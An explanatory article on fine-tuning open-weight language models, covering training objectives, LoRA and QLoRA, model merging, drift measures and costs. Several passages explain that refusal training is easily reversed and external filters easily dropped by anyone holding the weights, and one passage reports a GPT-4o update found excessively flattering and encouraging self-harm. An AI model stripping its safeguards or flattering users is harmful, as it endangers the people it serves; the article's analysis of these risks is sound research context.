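# Fine-Tuning Open-Weight AI Models: Specialisation, Loss of Safeguards and Drift from the Base Model

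## Open weights, safety training and the terms needed

Fine-tuning is additional training of an already trained AI model. A law firm might train a general-purpose chatbot on its own contracts, or a university might train one on texts in a minority language that the original developer neglected. To do this freely, they need a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The developers of the strongest systems mostly keep the weights on private servers. Others, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have posted the weights of some of their models online for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models.

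Before releasing a model, a developer normally trains it to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This training changes the model's weights, as does any later training by other people. A small amount of later training can make the model better at a narrow task, but it can also weaken the refusals, whether or not anyone intended that. Others can download the fine-tuned model and train it again, so the changes can accumulate from one model to the next.

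### Weights and gradient descent

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The network receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into numbers, passes these through its layers, multiplying by weights and adding the results, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

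Training sets those weights, and it needs a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. For text the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 costs 1.39, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and certainty costs nothing. Gradient descent works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. It then moves each weight a small way in the direction that lowers it:

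$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights, *L* is the loss on a batch of examples, ∇*L* is the gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) and η is the step size. Training then repeats this step on the next batch.

A toy model with a single weight *w* shows the arithmetic of training. Suppose it answers yes with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)) and no otherwise, and the right answer in the training data is always yes. The slope of the loss is *p* − 1. At *w* = 0, yes and no are equally likely, so the slope is −0.5. With a step size of 1, the first step takes *w* to 0.5 and the probability of yes to 0.62, and the second takes the probability to 0.71. The steps shrink as the predictions improve, and the tenth takes the probability just past 0.9. The update rule doesn't depend on the question or on who runs the training, so a developer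 teaching a model to refuse uses the same rule as a stranger teaching it to comply.

Unlike the toy example, a real network uses the same weights for all its answers, so a training step that improves one answer also shifts others, including answers to questions not in the training data.

### Pretraining, post-training and refusal

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The developer trains the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This stage lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, because all of these help with prediction. But it is awkward to talk to, because it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it.

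Post-training turns this network into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests with good replies, and gradient descent makes those replies more probable. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and the training process rewards the good ones, such as those that reach the right answer to a mathematics problem.

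Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers published the training data, which gives a rare view of how training is divided between stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for the version with 7 billion weights: 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, another 150 billion in a middle stage of more specialised text, and 45 billion for the family's post-training, about 0.7 per cent of the total. A second model in the paper had 37.5 billion tokens of post-training after 11.2 trillion of earlier training, an even smaller share.

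Token counts probably understate what post-training contributes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent gains in ability to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used. Post-training is also not sharply separated from earlier training. *Olmo 3* (2025), written by the model's developers, describes mixing instructions and worked reasoning into the earlier training to prepare the model for post-training.

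The term "base model" has two uses. Some researchers use it for the network straight out of pretraining, for which "pretrained model" is clearer. In discussions of fine-tuning, it means the released model that somebody then trains further, which has normally already been through post-training.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests reliably in post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and plenty of text answers dangerous questions helpfully. Developers therefore add examples in which a harmful request gets a polite refusal. One method uses preference pairs, as in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across many languages. The researchers had a model answer each harmful prompt several times. When the answers included both a refusal and an unsafe reply, they paired the two and marked the refusal as preferred. Short task requests in the safety data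 came almost always with refusals, so a model trained only on that data could easily learn to refuse any short request. To prevent this, the researchers also included ordinary instructions with ordinary answers.

The number of safety examples can be modest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse most of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe, gives the recipe's size as 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples (roughly 0.5 per cent) and 2,203 of the preference pairs (roughly 1.5 per cent). The total safety share is higher, since CoCoNot is only part of the safety data.

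What the model learns from these examples is stored in the same weights as everything else, so there is no separate refusal component that a developer could lock before release. The weights that help a model understand a chemistry question also help determine whether it answers, so later training on almost any subject can disturb the refusals. People who disturb them deliberately tend to succeed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

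### Filters outside the model

A commercial chatbot has further defences outside the weights. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. This software may include an external filter, a separate program that checks what the user types or what the model writes and blocks it if it looks harmful.

A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, which may help a company that puts an open model behind its own website. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this is well worth doing, but point out that disabling the filter is trivial for anyone who has the model. Such a person can run the model without the filter. Monitoring for misuse and banning accounts have the same weakness, since both work only when requests pass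 through servers that the developer controls. Once the weights are public, the safeguards that reliably come with every copy are the ones that training put into the weights.

### What a release hands over

These models are usually not open-source, though people often call them that. "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source,'" the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use and change it. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, also requires the training code and enough detail about the data for others to build something similar. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because their licence terms are restrictive and they come without training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable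 open releases analysed came with the data recipe the definition requires. Fully open models are exceptions. They include Olmo 3 and the family of six models that *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents from pretraining through to deployment.

The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters less for fine-tuning than the dispute over the terms might suggest. Further training requires the weights and the code to run them, but not the original training data. Without that data, however, someone who fine-tunes a typical open-weight model cannot look up which examples taught it to refuse, and so has little idea which refusals the new training is likely to disrupt.

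A customer of a closed model, by contrast, sends requests to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface) and receives replies. Some developers also offer fine-tuning this way, as OpenAI has with GPT-5, but the developer still holds the weights, can inspect the training data and can refuse the job. Someone who holds the weights needs nobody's permission and can train the model on any data, either by changing all the weights or by using a method that needs fewer computing resources, such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. They can also read and edit individual weights, run the model on a machine with no internet connection, or give the altered version away.

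AISI counts among the benefits of open models that users can keep their data private and build on something the provider cannot later change or discontinue. Some of the institute's safety research also depends on access to weights. In practice, hardware limits which models people can run. At two bytes per weight, a common format, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, far more than a desktop computer can handle. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and *K2-Horizon* presents its two smallest models, with 3.7 and 7 billion weights, as designed for consumer machines.

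A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because it controlled the service. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and every copy keeps working whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI could release a repaired version, but it would help only the users who chose to install it. Hugging Face could remove its own copy, which would put off many casual misusers, but anyone who had kept the file could post it elsewhere.

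How much this matters depends partly on how good the downloadable models are, and by late 2026 they were close to the best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leader was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have had stronger private models, which this method cannot count.

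The gap also depends on the test. In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison over 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Three months may therefore understate the gap.

### Measuring how far two models differ

Fine-tuning moves a model away from its base, and "drift" can mean two things here: a change in the weights or a change in behaviour. For behaviour, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same set of possible answers. For each answer, take the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's, and take the logarithm of that ratio. Then average the logarithms, weighting each answer by how often the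 tuned model gives it. With *P* for the tuned model and *Q* for the base:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Take the toy model again. Before training it says yes with probability 0.5, and after training with probability 0.9, so the probability of no has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

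The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural; in base 2 the same divergence is 0.53 bits. If someone had to guess from the answers alone which of the two models gave them, ten independent answers from the tuned model would typically favour the right guess by about 40 to 1.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. It also depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over the base model's answers instead gives 0.511 in this example. Researchers use both orders, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same one.

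For a language model, the possible answers at each step are all the tokens in its vocabulary. Researchers compute the divergence at each token, sum or average it over a reply, and then average over a chosen set of prompts. The choice of prompts matters a good deal, because a tuned model can score close to zero on cookery questions and far from zero on requests it refused before tuning. Two networks with different weights can compute the same probabilities, so zero divergence does not imply equal weights.

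## How fine-tuning changes a model's weights

Fine-tuning involves two largely separate choices. One is the training objective, which determines what counts as an improvement. The other is whether to train all the model's weights or only a small set of new ones added to them.

### One training step

Suppose a training example pairs the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the reply "It is Canberra". The software runs both through the network, which gives a probability of 0.8 to "It", 0.9 to "is", 0.2 to "Canberra" and 0.9 to the marker that ends the reply. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, about 2.04, and "Canberra" accounts for 1.61 of it.

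This is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the reply:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the request, *y_t* is the token at position *t* of a reply *T* tokens long, *y_{<t}* is the part of the reply before that token, and π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns.

The network gives every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the right one. If the network gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra", the right token, 0.2, the slopes are 0.7 and −0.8, so the update lowers the score of "Sydney" and raises that of "Canberra". At "is", which already had a probability of 0.9, the slope is only −0.1. Backpropagation then works from the output back through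 the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to turn these slopes into the slope for every weight that gradient descent needs.

Pretraining uses the same loss, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes differences in how developers apply it during fine-tuning. They usually leave the request's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than to predict what users type. They also take smaller steps. The developers of OLMo 2, for instance, used a peak step size thirty times smaller in supervised fine-tuning than in pretraining.

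### Rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own replies, such as an answer checker or a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs a good reply to copy. In a common method, the model writes several replies to the same request, and the software subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two replies out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right replies get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the right replies more probable and those of the wrong replies less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight replies are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

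Left to itself, this process can wander into odd text that happens to score well. A common remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference model, and to subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average of the reward *r* over the model's own replies, the second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. For a fixed reward, this objective has an exact solution. The optimal model's probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

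Suppose a reference model answers yes or no with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The best model under this objective says yes with probability 0.73 when β = 1, and above 0.9999 when β = 0.1. If the reference model gives a reply zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward, so training under this objective can only reweight replies that the reference model could already give.

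The penalty gives safeguards limited protection. Training computes it on the training requests, so a run on mathematics problems does not directly penalise a change in how the model answers a request for help with a weapon. Lambert reports that as reinforcement learning runs grew longer, the developers of many reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, dropped the penalty to let the model explore further.

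Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, pursues the same penalised objective without a separate reward model and without having the model write replies during training. It starts from the exact solution above and rearranges it, so that the reward of a reply becomes β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model did, plus a term that depends only on the request. For two replies to the same request, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs, where *y_c* is the reply marked as better and *y_r* the one marked as worse:

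$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \rho_c - \beta \ln \rho_r\right), \qquad \rho_i = \pi_\theta(y_i|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)$$

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and ρ_c and ρ_r are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the better and worse replies. The loss falls when training multiplies the better reply's probability by a larger factor than the worse reply's. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the better reply's probability and halving the worse one's lowers the loss to 0.63.

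The loss would also be 0.63 if the better reply's probability had halved and the worse one's had fallen to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall. The lost probability has to go to replies that appear nowhere in the training pairs, and nobody has a good account of how much this matters. When the pairs match a refusal against an unsafe answer, as in the safety training described earlier, lowering the loss widens the gap between those two replies but does little to control the probability of any other reply.

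### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Any of these objectives produces a slope, or gradient, for every weight, and full fine-tuning uses these gradients to adjust every weight. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why this takes much more memory than running the model. The software has to store a gradient for each weight. The usual optimiser, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, to decide how far to move it. These three extra numbers often take four bytes each, while the weight itself takes two. A model with 8 billion weights then needs 16 gigabytes for the weights and 96 gigabytes for the gradients and averages, plus memory for the intermediate results of the calculation.

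LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, takes its name from the form of the correction it trains. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices, by which the network multiplies the numbers passing through it. For such a matrix *W*, which stays frozen, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension *r* is the rank of the correction. (In practice the software also multiplies *BA* by a constant.) With *r* = 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. If the column is (1, 2, 0) and the row is (3, 0, 1), then

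$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 6 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The nine numbers in the table are computed from only six, but every row has to be a multiple of the same row. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, *B* has 4,096 × 8 numbers and *A* has 8 × 4,096, which makes 65,536 to train, or 0.39 per cent of the full matrix. At rank 2,048, *B* and *A* together would have as many numbers as the matrix itself, so there would be no reduction.

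The correction has few trained numbers, but it can change all 16.8 million weights. Its low rank limits the pattern of those changes, so the correction depends on only eight combinations of the 4,096 input numbers and can shift the output along only eight directions.

Training begins with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so *BA* is zero and the model starts out identical to the base model, as Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Rate Matters*. While *B* is close to zero, changes to *A* hardly affect the output, and learning speeds up as *B* grows. Training also skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so each step needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

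Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021, guessing from earlier research that the changes needed for a new task were simple enough for a low-rank correction to capture. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes their best-known test, in which they trained 37.7 million numbers, equal to about 0.02 per cent of GPT-3's 175 billion weights, and matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on two language tasks. Many variants followed, some advertised as large improvements. Lee and colleagues compared nine of them with plain LoRA on models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights. Once they had tuned the step size separately for each method, all ten performed within 1 to 2 per cent of one another.

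### Quantised LoRA

LoRA removes most of the gradients and running averages, so the frozen weights take up most of the memory. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports that a rank-8 correction for Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 22 million numbers. Training those numbers takes about 0.3 gigabytes by the arithmetic above, compared with 16 gigabytes for the frozen weights.

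QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the frozen part by quantising it, or rounding its weights to a coarse scale. The software divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scaling factor, and replaces each weight with the nearest of sixteen preset levels, the most that four bits can distinguish. In the usual format, NF4, the levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. When a layer's weights are needed for multiplication, the software expands them back to ordinary precision and then discards the expanded copy.

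Storing the weights this way reduces the 16 gigabytes to 4, plus a little for the scaling factors. Training four-bit weights directly would be difficult, because a typical training step is far too small to move a weight from one level to the next. QLoRA avoids this problem by keeping *B* and *A* in ordinary precision and updating only them. The rounding slightly damages the frozen model, but training the correction can make up for some of that damage.

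The method has since spread beyond supervised training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with LoRA on four-bit versions of Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. The larger model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 16 gigabytes at four bits.

### Separate files, merged weights and merged models

After training, *B* and *A* can stay in a separate file, called an adapter. The rank-8 adapter for Qwen3 8B would take up 44 megabytes at two bytes per number, so it is easy to send to someone who already has the model. One server can hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters, and apply a different adapter to each customer's request. The base model's weights don't change, so removing the adapter restores the model's original behaviour, including its refusals.

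The alternative is to compute *W* + *BA* once and save the result. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original, so the model runs as fast as before, and the saved file looks like any other model's. Someone who also has the base model can subtract its weights from the merged ones to recover the correction, but without the base model they can't tell how much of each weight came from fine-tuning.

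People routinely share both kinds of file, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. If someone trains the model further from merged weights, the "frozen" matrix already includes the earlier correction. If they use a KL penalty, the reference model is normally the merged model too, so the penalty keeps the new model close to the merged version rather than the original release. The rank limit also applies to each round separately, so two rank-8 corrections added together can have rank 16.

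A related technique merges whole models. Take two models that different people fine-tuned from the same base *W*₀, giving *W*₁ and *W*₂. Someone can add a share of each one's changes to the base without any further training:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \lambda_1 (W_1 - W_0) + \lambda_2 (W_2 - W_0)$$

If both shares are one half, this is a plain average. Merging is meant to give one model both specialities, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. For example, suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by one and then by the other. The base model's weights are 1 and 1. One person's training changes them to 2 and 1, another's to 1 and 2, and each new model doubles its input. Adding both changes in full gives 2 and 2, which quadruples the input. Changes that are harmless separately can interact when combined, so a merged model needs its own tests, including tests of what it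 refuses.

Commercial developers have also used merging. According to Lambert, Cohere made Command A by training specialised models and merging their weights. Several newer methods combine specialists through training instead. The final model writes its own replies, and the specialist models act as teachers for those replies. Moonshot AI used nine such specialists for Kimi K3.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

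Researchers have disagreed for years about how much performance is lost by training a correction with under one per cent of the weights instead of fine-tuning the full model. For an influential comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 requests with replies or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning on both kinds of data, while rank 256 matched it on the requests and replies but not on the plain text.

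Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning again, using ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searching for the best step size in every condition. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss, but only if the corrections covered all the layers. Hu and colleagues had recommended correcting only the attention matrices, which let the network relate tokens to one another. This approach did clearly worse, even with as many trained numbers. LoRA also needed steps about ten times larger than full fine-tuning, and in some settings large batches reduced its performance more.

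The company attributes the remaining failures to limited capacity. Earlier research on artificial data suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per trained number, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 replies with 400 tokens each therefore holds at most about 2 million bits, while the 22 million numbers in a rank-8 adapter could store 44 million. By the same estimate, 20 billion tokens of plain text could hold up to about 20 billion bits, but even a rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has only 0.7 billion numbers, enough for 1.4 billion bits. These bounds are rough, but they fit the gap that remained in the earlier study.

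O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on commercial work. They trained nine models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, so it is slightly too strong to say that the two methods perform the same. But LoRA achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3 to 13 per cent as many numbers. Most people adapting a model to one job would find it hard to notice such a small difference.

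Both studies judged success mainly by the loss, which can be misleading. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out customer-service procedures with branching steps, then had them talk to simulated customers while another model graded the conversations from 1 to 5. On travel bookings, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for task success and LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, depending on the rank. On insurance claims, the most complicated procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA at best 2.10. The LoRA models nearly always finished the conversation, but did so by skipping steps or missing information. At rank 32, LoRA had a lower loss on unseen travel conversations than full fine-tuning, 0.81 against 0.89, so choosing between them by loss would have meant choosing the worse agent.

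It is too early to generalise from this. Dennis and colleagues tried only one step size for LoRA, ten times the one for full fine-tuning. That follows Thinking Machines Lab's rule, but O'Neill and colleagues found that a ratio of about 33 worked best in their experiments. Dennis and colleagues also kept the constant in front of *BA* at 2 for every rank. Under the usual scaling it shrinks as the rank rises, so their updates at rank 128 were larger than usual, which may explain why the highest rank scored worst. With a second grading model, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller.

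Their analysis of the weights is less persuasive than the grades. They subtracted the base weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and found that even the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43 to 51 per cent of the change, measured by the squares of its entries. But full fine-tuning can spread its changes over thousands of directions whether or not the task requires it. The 2024 comparison had also found high-rank changes after full fine-tuning, yet LoRA has since matched full fine-tuning on other tasks.

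The capacity argument implies that very small corrections should be enough for reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per reply, however long the reply. One Thinking Machines Lab experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 replies each, so its rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, and rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in that experiment.

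Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this much further. Their method fixes a set of random changes to the weights in advance, then trains only a few numbers, shared across the whole network, that control the strength of each change. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights scored 91 per cent on school mathematics problems. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached 83 per cent. The gain is unclear, because the paper gives the model's score before this training as 76 per cent in the text and 88.2 per cent in a table. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 numbers produced 87 per cent of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights. A set of 196 numbers can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. The paper acknowledges that the pretraining data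 for Qwen models may also have included similar problems.

In other experiments, LoRA has performed worse than full fine-tuning. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), AI graders rewarded models according to a written marking scheme. Full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 or 0.330 depending on which graders supplied the reward, while rank-32 LoRA scored 0.295 every time, which may mean it could not benefit from better graders. *SRPO* (2026), by contrast, reports that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition.

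Raising the rank too far can also do harm. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics, starting from the pretrained model. Accuracy stayed between 76 and 79 per cent for ranks from 1 to 32, then fell to 73 at rank 64, 4.7 at rank 128 and 2.3 at rank 256. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to batch size, length of training and the schedule of step sizes. They tested only one model and don't claim that rank 128 is a general limit. Low ranks worked in both studies, and people with little hardware would choose those anyway.

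Much of the older literature is hard to use because of how the comparisons were run. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30 per cent had tuned the step size, and *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) traces some reported advantages to the choice of batch size. A gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning at one setting may therefore reflect the setting more than the method. The evidence that LoRA comes close to full fine-tuning is strongest when the dataset is modest, the corrections cover all layers and the step size has been tuned. Long branching procedures remain the most serious possible exception.

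Full fine-tuning and LoRA can reach the same task score but change a model's weights in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared them by breaking each weight matrix into its singular vectors, the directions along which the matrix acts, ordered by how strongly it stretches its input along each one. Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B only slightly adjusted the strongest directions. After LoRA, some of the strongest were new directions, called intruder dimensions, that bore little resemblance to any in the original matrix. They appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256 and were absent at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics. The weights of smaller RoBERTa models also differed in this way, although the two methods reached equivalent accuracy on the training task.

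## What specialising a model costs and what it gains

LoRA and full fine-tuning need very different amounts of memory, but the computation for either depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), gave the usual rule of thumb. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about this many arithmetic operations:

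$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's inputs. Earlier layers need the input gradients to compute their own. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses this two-to-four split.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and somebody else fine-tunes it on 10 million, perhaps 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

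$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 7.2\times10^{23}$$

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8\times10^{17}$$

Pretraining takes 1.5 million times as many operations as fine-tuning. This is the ratio of the token counts, because the model's size cancels out. *D* counts every token processed, including repeats, so three passes over the fine-tuning examples would lower the ratio to 500,000.

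We can estimate a realistic chip speed from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours for about 15 trillion tokens, according to figures collected by the software developer Simon Willison. By the rule above, each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100. At that speed, the fine-tuning run would take about 24 minutes on one H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, so the run would cost about $1.20. Pretraining the base model at the same speed and price would cost about $1.8 million.

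GPU rental prices fluctuate considerably. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and chips for immediate rental had sold out. For a run this small, finding an available GPU may be harder than paying for one.

LoRA doesn't compute slopes for the frozen weights, which saves two of the six operations in full fine-tuning. The other four are still needed because the software has to run the forward pass and carry slopes back to the corrections in earlier layers. For a square matrix of width *n* and a correction of rank *r*, Thinking Machines Lab counts 2*n*² + 6*nr* multiply-adds, against 3*n*² for full fine-tuning. With *n* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, LoRA takes 67 per cent as many multiply-adds as full fine-tuning.

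So LoRA saves about 40 cents on the example run, but the memory saving matters far more. Full fine-tuning of this model needs 112 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, and an H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory. LoRA needs a little over 16, so the job fits on one chip.

The rule leaves out the computation needed to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues considered this computation small for texts shorter than about twelve times the width of the model's layers. For a width of 4,096, the limit is about 49,000 tokens, which covers most fine-tuning examples but not a long legal file or a large body of code.

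### What fine-tuning costs in practice

Thinking Machines Lab also sells fine-tuning by the token through Tinker, a service that offers only LoRA. The table shows the cost of one pass over 10 million tokens, based on the training prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* as of November 2026.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Price per million tokens | Cost of 10 million tokens |
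|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $4.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $7.37 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $4.84 | $48.40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $14.58 | $145.80 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $320.00 |

The prices for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are based on a limit of 256,000 tokens per example, and a higher limit raises the price. Kimi K2.6, for example, costs $4.84 with a limit of 32,000 tokens and $15.40 with a limit of 128,000.

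All the models in the table except Qwen3 8B are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, but only a few run for each token, so a model with 117 billion weights can take little more compute to train than one with 8 billion. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training thousands of models, therefore puts only the active weights into the formula.

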